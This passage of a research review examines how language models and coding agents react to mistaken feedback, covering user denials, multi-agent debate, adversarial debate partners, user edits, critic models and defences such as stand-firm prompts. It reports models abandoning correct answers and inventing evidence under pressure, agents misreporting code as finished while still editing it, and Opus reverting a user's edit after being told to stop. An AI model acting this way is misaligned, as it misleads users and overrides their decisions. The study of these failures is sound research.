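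*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that methods for improving self-correction don't explain why producing text should make its errors harder to detect. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes a workaround: having the model review its work in a new session, where the work arrives as outside input. The paper doesn't measure whether this removes the blind spot.

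Self-Correction Bench contains only errors, so it can't be used to test whether a more critical model would also "correct" steps that were right. Prompts like "Wait" carry that risk, since even "Are you sure?" can make a model abandon correct answers.

### When the user rejects an answer

In Tsui's tests, the user makes a mistake but doesn't dispute anything the model has written. Models respond quite differently to an objection. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured the confidence of Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview with and without a memory of their first answer. Choosing an answer made the models more confident in it, and therefore reluctant to change it. But they also gave far more weight to advice against their answer than to advice in its favour, which doesn't fit Bayesian updating. These biases could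 explain why a model overlooks its own errors but abandons a correct answer when someone objects.

Researchers call tests of such objections gaslighting. In *Reasoning Models Are More Easily Gaslighted Than You Think*, an early test of reasoning models, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked questions about images and answered every correct reply with a confident denial. Average accuracy fell by 25.6 points for o4-mini, 26.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 28.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Since the denials followed only correct answers, these drops correspond to corruption rates of about 35%, 39% and 42%. In Ming and colleagues' test on school science, o4-mini lost only about five points after a complaint without a reason, perhaps because it was surer of those answers.

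Zhu and colleagues then built GaslightingBench-R from 1,025 of these questions, giving priority to those on which the models had changed their answers after a denial. Accuracy on this set fell by more than 53 points. This drop is weak evidence of how often a denial succeeds in general, because the researchers chose the questions for their effect on the same three models.

### Which kind of pressure does the damage

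*Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of pressure separately on 1,013 questions about videos. With ordinary instructions, Gemini 3 Pro abandoned 54.8% of its correct answers when the user denied them, and Qwen3-VL, a large open model, abandoned 71.9%. An instruction to trust the video over the user lowered these rates to 8.7% and 64.0%.

The next table gives the share of correct answers that the models lost with this protective instruction:

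| Message | Gemini, multiple choice | Gemini, open questions | Qwen, multiple choice | Qwen, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger about a "basic mistake" | 2.6% | 10.3% | 4.6% | 42.4% |
| The same anger, plus "That's not the right answer" | 5.7% | 12.8% | 33.9% | 45.9% |
| Disappointment, plus "That's not the right answer" | 9.8% | 12.0% | 82.6% | 50.3% |
| Denial that asserts something false | 6.9% | 10.6% | 82.8% | 49.0% |
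| "The professor said your answer is incorrect" | 17.3% | 12.4% | 74.3% | 39.0% |

On multiple-choice questions, the explicit denial caused most of the harm. Adding one sentence of denial to the angry message raised Qwen's rate from 4.6% to 33.9%. Tone also mattered, since the rate reached 82.6% when the same sentence followed an expression of disappointment. On open questions, anger alone was almost as harmful as anger with a denial. Some of these changes may be random variation between attempts. When Tang and colleagues removed the randomness from sampling, Qwen's overall rate after a denial fell from 64.0% to 50.8%.

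The message that appealed to a professor's authority was the most damaging one for Gemini on multiple-choice questions, but it did less damage to Qwen than a message that combined disappointment with a denial. The study didn't test a plain denial without emotion, authority or a false claim, so it can't isolate the effect of mentioning the professor.

Gemini lost 7.6% of its correct answers after a neutral "Are you sure?", and Qwen lost 17.4%. Across both question formats, Qwen lost 25.9% after angry messages without a denial and 40.6% after angry messages with one. The comparison with the neutral question is less certain than the others, because the paper lists the same angry-message results under ordinary instructions in one table and under the protective instruction in another. The results seem more likely to come from the protective instruction, since Gemini's rates are far below the 54.8%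 it showed without one.

Models sometimes invented evidence when they gave in to a user's false objection. Qwen correctly said that an athlete was in an indoor arena, but after the user denied this, it described a clear blue sky behind the athletes. Another agent that relied on this reply would receive a false observation as well as a wrong answer.

Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL both date from 2025. The newer GPT-6 models resisted challengers who were wrong fairly well in Basta and colleagues' experiment, but the test was different, so the results don't show how much models have improved.

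### How a correct agent gives way in debate

In a typical debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers as feedback and revise their own over one or more rounds. A majority vote then decides the result.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Two rounds of debate produced lower accuracy than a vote on the first answers in 21 of 30 combinations of group and dataset. A correct agent was most likely to switch to a wrong answer when no other agent agreed with it. Some agents kept their correct answer in the first round but switched in the second. Telling the agents they would earn a payoff for correct answers didn't reduce these switches, and in many cases it increased them.

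Deferring to a majority can be reasonable. Suppose three agents each answer 70% of yes/no questions correctly and make independent mistakes. When two of them disagree with the third, the probability that the third is right and the pair wrong is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063, and the probability that the pair is right and the third wrong is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147. The pair is therefore right 70% of the time. But if the pair always make the same mistakes, their agreement counts as only one opinion, and each side is equally likely to be right. Copies of one model probably fall between these two cases, so an agent that treats them as independent will defer too often.

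Shared mistakes also limit how much a panel of judges can improve on a single judge. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small models judge whether answers were correct, given the reference answer. The best three-judge panel scored 89.61% by majority vote, against 89.55% for the best single judge. Debate lowered accuracy in every configuration. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.04% after debating, while one copy scored 87.81% alone, and the best debate among different models ended 3.29 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict gives the agents little to examine, so a confident wrong verdict can mislead an agent that was right.

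Many debates between agents fail even though no correct agent gave in to the group. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65, the agents reinforced one another's wrong assumptions, and in 17 a correct answer appeared but the final selection missed it. The other 18 included both correct agents conforming to a wrong group and discussions that deteriorated through repetition or changes of format. Conformity was therefore the main cause of at most 18 failures, and resisting group pressure would not have prevented most of the 100.

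### When debate helps

Li and colleagues also found that cooperative debate raised the accuracy of all five models by 1.0 to 2.9 points over a single answer, averaged over seven text datasets. Debate scored between 0.2 points below and 1.3 points above a majority vote over five independent answers, so most of the gain seems to come from having several answers. InternVL3-14B was an exception on visual puzzles, scoring 40.2% with one answer, 43.2% with voting and 54.2% with debate.

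Debate in which one agent is assigned to oppose another did much worse. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average from 51.0% to 38.2%, but Qwen2.5-14B's by only 1.7 points. The opposing agent resembles a hypercritical judge because it objects whether or not the answer is right.

Mixed groups sometimes benefited in Wynn and colleagues' tests too. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU for a group with one copy of each model, and from 88.4% to 92.8% on GSM8K for GPT-4o-mini with two copies of Llama.

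### Debate with an adversary

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, compared honest and hostile partners directly. They started with three copies of Llama-3.1-70B and replaced one with gpt-oss-120b, a model from another family. The hostile version received a plausible wrong answer in advance and instructions to argue for it confidently. The table shows how the honest agents fared on hard mathematics problems:

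| Third agent | Answers changed in first revision | Share of changes that ended in a wrong answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Llama | 12.3% | 89.1% | 42% |
| Honest gpt-oss | 42.2% | 35.2% | 71% |
| Hostile gpt-oss | 44.2% | 90.0% | 22% |

The agents changed their answers about as often for the hostile partner as for the honest one, so they don't seem to have become more cautious with it.

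The share of harmful changes is almost the same with a third Llama as with the adversary, although final accuracy is 20 points lower with the adversary. This share was already close to its maximum with three Llamas, and it isn't a corruption rate because it also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. Under Nilayam and colleagues' formula, which uses this share, adding an unknown partner is worthwhile unless the chance that it is hostile exceeds about 98%. If final accuracy is used instead, the limit falls to 59%, or 29 / (29 + 20), because an honest partner raises accuracy by 29 points and a hostile one lowers it by 20.

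An honest partner can also help a group that already contains an adversary. Nilayam and colleagues made one Llama agent hostile and looked at problems that both honest agents had initially solved. In 30.8% of cases, at least one honest agent abandoned its correct answer. Replacing one honest Llama with an honest gpt-oss reduced this rate to 6.1%. Part of the improvement may arise because gpt-oss is one of the two agents counted and may be better at keeping its own correct answers. With GPT-4.1 in place of Llama, the same substitution lowered the rate from 9.1% to 5.4%. These adversaries argued for errors that the other agents could check, so subtler deception might do more harm.

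### Trusting feedback according to its source

One simple response to these results is to have an agent trust feedback according to its source, for example by ranking a test runner above a user and a user above an unknown website. When the agent can't check a criticism, the source's record may be the best evidence it has. An agent that distrusted every partner would also have missed the 29-point gain from honest gpt-oss. Some models already learn such a ranking in training. Chen and colleagues cite work on an instruction hierarchy in which system messages outrank users and users outrank tools.

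But that hierarchy governs whose instructions to follow, and someone with authority over a task can still be wrong about the facts. A user can decide that a recipe should be vegan, but saying that 5 × 16 is 96 doesn't make it true. An agent that treats both statements as instructions will adopt the user's factual errors.

A model's reliability as a judge also varies by subject. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B judged mathematics answers with 95.9% accuracy but general reasoning answers with only 58.7%. If it makes mistakes equally often on correct and wrong answers, and an agent's draft has a 10% chance of being wrong, then by Bayes' rule a complaint raises that chance to 72% in mathematics but only to 14% in general reasoning. The agent therefore has good reason to revise its draft after a complaint about mathematics, but to keep it after one about general reasoning.

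A model's name isn't enough to identify a source of feedback, because the model's instructions can change its judgement. An instruction to be lenient lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy as a judge from 86.8% to 76.6%. An instruction to be strict lowered Phi-4-mini's from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned at length. The accuracy of two stronger judges, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, varied by at most 0.55 points across six such instructions when they gave quick verdicts. An agent that sees only the judge's comment can't tell which instructions the judge was given.

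Even a source with an excellent record can mislead. A test runner can return a stale report, and an attacker can take over a trusted partner. In Nilayam and colleagues' experiment, replacing honest gpt-oss with the hostile version lowered final accuracy by 49 points, because the group was attacked and also lost the honest partner's help.

Trusting a source is most dangerous when an agent does it instead of checking the source's claims. Chen and colleagues' models resisted wrong claims from outside until they were instructed to trust such claims without checking. An agent should therefore treat even a reliable source's record on similar questions only as a starting estimate, which a direct check can override.

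The same applies to the agent's own draft. The agent's past accuracy on similar tasks is evidence that the draft is right, but the fact that the agent wrote it is not. That accuracy should count against an objection from a less reliable source.

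## Wrong feedback in coding and other multi-step tasks

An agent working on a coding project produces a repository of files that depend on one another, and a wrong comment can damage part of it while leaving the rest intact. Suppose the function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n must also reject negative inputs and keep its name, because another file calls it by that name. A reviewer wrongly objects to the formula. The agent switches to n(n−1)/2, keeps the check for negative inputs, and gives the function a clearer name. The false criticism has made the sum wrong, and the renaming, a side effect of the revision, has broken the other file's call.

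SWE-bench, a widely used set of real bug reports, counts a task as solved only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do. This catches side effects, but a patch that breaks one requirement gets the same score as a patch that breaks all of them. Bui's method scores each requirement separately, so the two patches get different scores.

Edits also persist, so the agent builds its next step on the changed files, and a single edit can make an earlier test report out of date. Some actions are hard to reverse. If an assistant deletes an alarm when it should have changed the time, a better reply in the next round doesn't bring the alarm back. An interruption can also derail a long task even when the criticism is right.

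### How often real users push back

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects nearly 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public repositories. In sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back against the agent's work in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. A language model labelled the pushback as corrections, rejections or failure reports. The developers had all chosen to install a logging tool, so they are probably keener on coding agents than most.

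The labels record that a user objected, but not whether the user was right, and other figures in the dataset don't settle this either. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into users' commits, but users who discard good code by mistake also lower that figure. The model also rated each session's success, but many of the lowest-rated sessions failed because the user interrupted before the agent could deliver anything. In 4.6% to 8.0% of sessions, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, the user changed the goal partway through, and an objection of that kind is a new requirement.

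Even a small share of mistaken objections would add up. The average session has about 13 prompts. If one objection in ten were mistaken (a figure chosen only for illustration), ten sessions would contain about six mistaken objections. To measure the real share, researchers would have to restore each repository to its state before the objection and test it.

### Repeated requests to improve sound code

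Controlled experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know the state of the code. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, studied refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). They chose 50 short Java solutions to textbook problems and ten highly graded student projects to leave little room for improvement. A simulated user asked Codex or Claude Code to refactor the code further, ten times in a row, without naming a fault or a goal. Each of five models worked on all 60 codebases, for 3,000 turns in total.

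The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of those turns (15%). The first pass was often worthwhile, since measures of complexity and technical debt dropped sharply after it, but these measures then levelled off while the agents kept editing. Even excluding all 300 first turns, the agents edited the code in at least 83% of the rest.

When an agent left the code alone, it usually refused outright (378 of the 454 turns), and it often also asked for a concrete goal. Agents sometimes resumed editing after refusing. On the textbook problems, Claude Opus 4.8 first stopped editing after about three turns, earlier than any other model, but over the remaining turns it changed 6.69 times as many lines as the original program contained. GPT-5.5 changed only 0.40 times the original number of lines after its first stop, but it usually stopped so late that it had few turns left. Claude Sonnet 4.6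 is a fairer comparison because it stopped around the fifth turn, and it then changed 1.44 times the original number of lines.

Jiang and colleagues also report that agents edited code in the same turn in which they declared it finished. On the student projects, Opus did this in 71.7% of the turns that contained such a declaration. That figure may well be too high, because the keyword search that identified declarations could also flag a turn in which an agent tidied one class and remarked that another was already clean. The researchers put the search's precision at 0.72 by counting every flagged turn with an edit as a false alarm, but they also count those same turns, about 167 in all, as contradictions.

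It's debatable whether "refactor further" is misleading feedback. It implies that something is left to improve, but a user is entitled to ask for changes, and some of this behaviour is obedience. The researchers also didn't check whether the programs still worked, so the experiment gives no corruption rate. The result is closer to Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that agents often edit code that already contains the right fix. This experiment adds repeated requests, and shows that an agent that had already judged the code finished could start editing again without new evidence. More reasoning didn't prevent this. In a test on one program, GPT-5.5 undid and redid more of its own work at higher reasoning-effort settings.

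### When the user edits the code

Users can also change the files themselves. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that users changed the repository in 59.0% of the SWE-chat sessions they analysed. Their benchmark, SWE-Touch, tests what happens when such a change is wrong.

The researchers took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. For 192 of them, a separate agent wrote a small, plausible edit that conflicts with the task, about seven lines long on average. The edit had to leave the task unsolved both on its own and with the known correct repair added on top. When the agent being tested reached the relevant code, the benchmark applied the edit and sent a message from a simulated user who believed the edit was right. This could happen up to three times. The first message was friendly, the second was firmer,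 and in the third the user insisted that the agent stop rewriting their code.

| Model | Solved without the edit | Solved with the edit | Previously solved tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | 5.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | 21.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | 18.5% |
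| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | 39.2% |

The average loss was 7.7 points. The last column resembles a corruption rate, and it can differ between models with similar values in the first column. MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3.7 Max solved about the same share of tasks on their own, but MiniMax lost more than twice as many of those tasks.

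Some of these losses are due to chance, since an agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Based on the majority result of three runs, the nine models together lost 215 of 1,356 solved tasks (15.9%). They also gained 71 of 444 unsolved ones (16.0%), although the edit was designed to hinder them. If chance causes as many losses as gains, it accounts for about a third of the 215 losses.

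Tan and colleagues then looked at 526 failed runs with the edit, all on tasks the same model had solved without it. GPT 5.5 classified each failure without seeing which model had produced it. In 63.3% of these runs, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. In 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with something else that was wrong, and in 11.6% it had repaired only part of the affected code.

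The 63.3% is a share of these failures, not the rate at which agents accept a wrong edit. It corresponds to about 333 runs, or 6% of the 5,399 scored runs with the edit. The share varied widely between models. Both MiniMax models and DeepSeek V4 Pro had kept the conflicting code in more than 70% of their failures, compared with 17.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus more often removed the user's code and then wrote a faulty replacement.

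The strongest models did worse on harder tasks. On DeepSWE, where the reference solutions change 730 lines on average, Opus fell from 56% to 46% and GPT 5.5 from 64% to 56%. Each model attempted 25 tasks twice, so a ten-point drop is a difference of only five runs.

### Does an edit count as feedback?

Like a critical comment, an edit points to a place in the code and proposes a fix, and the accompanying message adds a verdict. But an edit takes effect before the agent has read it, whereas a comment leaves the decision to the agent. The agent can therefore safely ignore a wrong comment, but if it ignores a wrong edit, the wrong code stays in the repository and the task fails.

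Further tests by Tan and colleagues suggest that the edit to the code causes most of the drop in success. They tested the message and the edit separately on four models. The message alone changed success by between −2.0 and +3.0 points, and the edit alone lowered it by 1.0 to 9.5 points. Each condition had only one run of 200 tasks, so differences of two or three points mean little. In a larger test, edits that moved the code slightly closer to the solution changed average success by only 0.1 points, so an outside change to the code doesn't seem to be harmful in itself.

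It seems reasonable to count an announced edit as feedback, because it is a proposed fix that the user has already applied. A silent edit comes with no claim and is more like a bug that a colleague introduced. Tests should separate the two, because resisting an announced edit requires the agent to judge the user's claim, whereas it can resist a silent edit only if it notices that the files have changed.

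The benchmark's scoring also doesn't account for whether the agent has the authority to undo the user's edit. Opus typically reverted the edit, which counts as a success if the tests pass, even after the user has told it to stop. A real user may have changed the requirement on purpose, so it would often be better to point out the conflict and ask which version to keep, but the benchmark gives no credit for doing so.

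### Accurate warnings that lower success

Automated reviewers can watch an agent and step in when a run seems to be going wrong. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict failure from the agent's steps so far. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the step from the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time, but the test steps came from only 21 tasks.

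When the predicted risk passed a threshold, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The researchers tested each response with adjusted and unadjusted risk estimates, which gives four set-ups. The table shows success without the critic and with the best of the four set-ups. HotPotQA has questions that require several facts, GAIA has tasks for a general assistant, and ALFWorld has simulated household tasks. The last two columns give the paper's recovery and disruption rates for HotPotQA and GAIA combined, which are meant to be the same quantities as c and γ.

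| Model | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld | Recovery | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 25% | 15% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% | 17% | 22% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.0% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% | 12% | 35% |

The order of the models fits the results, with MiniMax the easiest to disrupt and the hardest to rescue. But according to the underlying counts, the critic rescued 58 of GLM's runs and spoiled 13, which would be a clear gain, yet GLM's success didn't rise on either benchmark. Elsewhere, Vasudev and colleagues describe the same recovery rates as rates per intervention, so the counts may not refer to whole tasks.

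In two smaller samples, the disruptions and recoveries account for the net change in success. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the critic disrupted 11 of Qwen's 58 successes and recovered 7 of its 42 failures, a net loss of four. In a 50-task trial on ALFWorld, the disruption rate was about 56% and the recovery rate only 12%, yet success rose by 4.7 points. Only 10.7% of the runs would have succeeded without the critic, so there were few successes to disrupt, and the critic met the break-even condition. The researchers recommend running a trial of this kind before deploying such a critic.

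Good predictions helped so little partly because the warning contained no diagnosis, only a notice that the action might lead to failure and a request to reconsider. Better predictions would not have changed much either. The researchers estimated that a perfect critic, which intervened only on runs that were going to fail, would have raised success on HotPotQA by 4.0 to 7.7 points.

The interruptions themselves also did harm. Random interruptions, as frequent as the critic's, lowered Qwen's success on HotPotQA from 57% to 49%. When the critic determined the timing, success was between 51% and 55% at similar thresholds. All the observed losses came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would otherwise have answered correctly almost at once. For example, one question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the correct answer,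 Laurie Metcalf, but the critic intervened and the agent started a search. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps before answering.

MiniMax gave no answer to 3.3% of HotPotQA questions without the critic and 46.1% with it. Much of its drop in performance therefore came from unfinished tasks, which a test that counts only wrong answers would miss. Qwen scored 53% when the critic could intervene only after the fifth step, about the same as when the critic chose its own timing, compared with 57% without the critic.

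### Reviewing an action before it runs

A reviewer can also check each action before the agent carries it out, while there is still nothing to undo. *Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026) applies this to tool calls, the commands an agent uses to operate other software. GPT-4o proposed a call, a second model reviewed it, and GPT-4o revised the call if the reviewer found an error.

On single-turn tasks with o3-mini as the reviewer, the paper reports a correction rate ("helpfulness") of 36.8% and a corruption rate ("harmfulness") of 11.7%, and presents this ratio of about 3 to 1 as favourable.

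However, GPT-4o already made the right call in 90.9% of the cases where a suitable tool existed, so helpfulness would have to be about 10 times harmfulness for the review to break even. If the reported rates were shares of all wrong and all correct responses, the review would have gained 3.3 points and lost 10.6, but accuracy actually rose to 91.8%. The rates would fit if both were instead shares of the cases in which the reviewer asked for a revision, though Ta and colleagues don't define them that way. The comparison between reviewers is probably still informative. With the same instructions, GPT-4o as reviewer had lower helpfulness (34.9%) and higher harmfulness (12.9%).

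Many of the reviewer's false objections were that valid tool calls were incomplete because they contained no results, even though the calls hadn't run yet. Adding an instruction that a tool call is complete by itself cut redundant review rounds from 23% to 8% of cases. A reviewer can thus misjudge which stage the work has reached even when it interprets the task correctly.

On longer customer-service tasks, review by a second copy of GPT-4o raised average success from 48.7% to 55.8%. The whole gain came from the telecom tasks, where success rose from 41.2% to 64.0%, while airline and retail tasks got slightly worse. Violations of company policy fell from 31% to 18% of failures, and needless talk rose from 10% to 27%. The average task took 2.4 times as long. The researchers didn't measure helpfulness and harmfulness on these tasks, so it's unclear how many otherwise successful runs the reviewer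 caused to fail.

### Feedback that changes the agent itself

Wrong feedback can affect later tasks if the agent learns from it. An agent may store a false lesson in its memory, or its developer may use the feedback to update the model's weights. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the second case with Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small open model that worked through a stream of AI research tasks. A simulated user graded and commented on each result once.

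Their method, Self-Rewarded Exploration, uses the feedback indirectly:

1. The agent completes the task and receives the user's feedback.
2. A frozen copy of the original model turns the task, the attempt and the feedback into a scoring guide.
3. The agent makes seven new attempts in copies of the workspace, without seeing the feedback.
4. The frozen copy scores these attempts with the guide.
5. Training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

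The researchers then gave deliberately misleading feedback at rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. After 20 training steps, the model had improved less on unseen tasks, for which it had received no feedback, than it did with accurate feedback. It still scored higher than before training, even at the 80% rate. Because the scores come from the end of those 20 steps, they don't show whether the harm would fade once the feedback was accurate again, or build up over the full stream of 1,800 tasks.

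The last step of the method explains part of this resistance. Write the score of attempt k as

r̂ₖ = rₖ + b + eₖ

where rₖ is the score it deserves, b is an error shared by all seven attempts and eₖ is an error specific to this one. Subtracting the group's average removes b. If an unfair complaint makes the guide harsher and every attempt loses 0.1, the differences between attempts stay the same and so does the training signal. The errors eₖ don't cancel. A user who insists on n(n−1)/2 could produce a guide that gives wrong programs the higher scores, and training would then favour them.

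Surprisingly, the model also did better with 80% misleading feedback than with a guide based on the task description alone. The guide in the misleading condition also drew on the agent's first attempt, which the task-only guide didn't use. The attempt may have supplied the useful information, so the result doesn't show that misleading feedback is better than none. A guide based on the task and the attempt, without the feedback, would separate the effect of the attempt from that of the feedback.

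## Ways to resist wrong feedback and still accept valid corrections

### Instructions to stand firm

The simplest defence is a sentence in the prompt telling the agent to keep its answer unless the criticism contains new evidence. Bui tested such a rule with five Gemini models on SycEval, a set of open-ended academic questions. The rule lowered the average corruption rate from 11.8% to 5.7%. But balanced accuracy fell for every model, and the published figures imply that the average correction rate dropped from about 62% to 46%.

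Bui also wrote four prompts that told models, in increasingly strong terms, to resist criticism, and tested them on 476 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic benchmark. The simulated user disputed a correct answer in half of its hints and pointed out a real mistake in the other half. As the wording became stronger, the models rejected more of both the mistaken and the valid hints.

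This trade was still worthwhile on these questions, because the strongest prompt raised balanced accuracy by 4.4 to 7.4 points over no prompt on the four models tested. A model that gives in to most objections can gain a lot from being firmer, but the models on SycEval had less room to improve because they already kept about 88% of their correct answers.

Standing firm does more harm while the agent's work is unfinished. In a small coding test, a simulated user sent Gemini 3.5 Flash mostly valid bug reports before the agent had finished its work. With no instruction, the agent edited the code after all 14 valid reports. With the stand-firm rule, it left the code unchanged after 6 of 11 valid reports.

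Some models barely respond to an instruction not to change their answers without a reason. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) tested this instruction on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. After the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the instruction reduced the share of correct answers the model lost from 7.9% to 7.3% and raised the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.4% to 14.2%.

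Lee then tried to make the model less likely to change its answers by modifying its internal activations. The strongest setting reduced the corruption rate from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced the correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5%, so accuracy stayed the same. Applying the change only when a predictor classified the first answer as right gained at most 0.4 points of accuracy. A perfect predictor would have gained 6.9 points, so the hard part is identifying which first answers are right.

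Giving the model room to reason worked better. When Lee raised the limit on Qwen3-4B's reply from 96 to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), its correction rate rose from 12.3% to 43.2% and its corruption rate from 8.4% to 13.6%. The user's challenge had lowered accuracy by 1.3 points under the shorter limit, but raised it by 5.7 points under the longer one. Qwen3-8B's correction rate nearly doubled, to 43.1%, with almost no change in its corruption rate. The challenge contained no reasons, so these results may not apply to false but detailed criticism.

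### Recording claims before reading the reply

A bare complaint lowered the confidence of the models Bui tested by about the same amount whether their work was right or wrong. The strongest models even lost more confidence in correct work than in incorrect work. Bui's method, Thinking-in-Bets, tries to prevent this by having the agent write down what it has checked before it reads the feedback. It is named after a book by Annie Duke, who advises people to record their beliefs before they learn how a decision turned out.

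In an interactive task, the method works as follows:

1. The agent finishes its turn and runs whatever checks it can.
2. Before it sees the reply, an extra model call lists three to ten claims on which the work depends. Each claim has a confidence p between 0 and 1 and a piece of evidence, such as a passing test, or the note "none (guess)". The record also lists rejected options, so that the agent doesn't return to them.
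3. The agent receives the reply with the record attached as a private note. It works out which claims the reply concerns and leaves the others alone.
4. It chooses one of four actions, depending on its confidence in those claims and on how specific the reply is.
5. After any checks, it updates p. It keeps the claim if p is at least 0.5 and fixes the work if p is lower.

The four actions are:

| | Vague reply | Specific reply |
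|---|---|---|
| **p is 0.5 or more** | Keep the work and ask which case failed | Check the reported problem, and revise only if the check finds an error |
| **p is below 0.5** | Ask one question before editing if several doubtful claims could be the target | Fix the claim in question and preserve the rest |

The earlier example of a program that passes 153 tests comes from one of Bui's coding sessions on httpx, a Python library for web requests. Over four turns, the user asked for a class that preserves cookies while a program logs in to a server. Before the fifth message, the agent recorded with 0.95 confidence that the class updates the cookies before it sends the final request, citing a passing test. The user then complained that the cookie handling didn't seem right and told the agent to redo it.

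Because the claim was strong and the complaint was vague, the agent kept the code, explained how it worked and asked which case needed changing. All the tests still passed. Without the record, the same model apologised and moved the cookie handling to another part of the file, which caused the three failures.

If the user had written instead that the cookies disappear when the server asks for a second login, the agent would have had to test that case and change the code only if the test failed. The same complaint would have led to an edit if the agent had rated its handling of repeated logins at 0.4.

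Bui uses three schedules for writing the record:

- Always-On Betting writes it before every reply, which suits finished work under review.
- On-Demand Betting first asks the agent how confident it is that its work is correct and complete, and writes the record only if the answer is below 0.9.
- Draft-First Betting is for tasks without a user. The agent lists the claims behind its draft and rechecks the least certain ones before submitting.

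### Results on finished work

The record had its largest effect in a review of code patches. After a complaint that named no failing case, the five models reversed 12.2% of their correct judgements that a patch met a requirement (744 of 6,074) without the record, and 0.02% (1 of 6,130) with it.

In this test the agent judged patches but did not edit them, so a false reversal changed its verdict without breaking any code. A plain instruction to stand firm also achieved much of the reduction. In a separate comparison on SWE-Together, one of the two patch benchmarks, the average false-reversal rate for the four smaller models was 15.9% without help, 13.2% with an unrelated instruction of the same length, 4.4% with the stand-firm rule and 1.0% with the full record.

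The report review tested both rates and the timing of the record. Each of the five models received 15 correct drafts with mistaken criticism and five flawed drafts with a valid correction:

| Method | False reversals | Valid fixes |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 54.7% (41 of 75) | 96% (24 of 25) |
| Record written after reading the criticism | 45.3% (34 of 75) | 96% (24 of 25) |
| Record written before, without confidence values | 42.7% (32 of 75) | 92% (23 of 25) |
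| Full record written before | 12.0% (9 of 75) | 92% (23 of 25) |

The timing comparison is good evidence for the idea behind the method, because both versions used the same instructions for the record and the same revision rules. The comparison without confidence values also changed the revision rule, so it doesn't isolate the effect of those values. With only 25 flawed drafts, one missed fix doesn't show whether the record makes agents less open to correction.

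This table does not include the stand-firm rule. In a separate comparison on the same 20 drafts, the rule produced 4 false reversals in 75 and the full record produced none. The full record produced 9 in the table's comparison, so its results differed more between the two comparisons than they differed from the rule's in the separate comparison.

A harder test used 110 programming tasks. The agent submitted a patch, a reviewer disputed one requirement, and hidden tests determined whether the reviewer was right. The table averages the false-reversal rates of the four smaller models and pools their counts of valid bug reports:

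| Method | False reversals after mistaken complaints | Valid bug reports with no edit |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 16% | 25 of 98 (26%) |
| Stand-firm rule | 5% | 31 of 107 (29%) |
| Strongest stubbornness prompt | 12% | 27 of 114 (24%) |
| Record with confidence but no evidence | 4% | 32 of 97 (33%) |
| Full record | 6% | 42 of 95 (44%) |

The record protected correct code, but no better than the one-sentence rule, and agents with the full record ignored more of the valid reports. The last column understates the number of bugs that remained, because an edit doesn't always fix the bug. The strongest stubbornness prompt protected correct code less here than the plain rule did, so more forceful wording doesn't always make an agent firmer.

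The method did better on Humanity's Last Exam when the criticism contained a hint. In that setting, its balanced accuracy matched or beat that of the stubbornness prompts on every model, but it led the better of the rule and the strongest prompt by at most 2.4 points. Without a hint, the strongest prompt beat the method on two of the four models.

### When the record locks in mistakes

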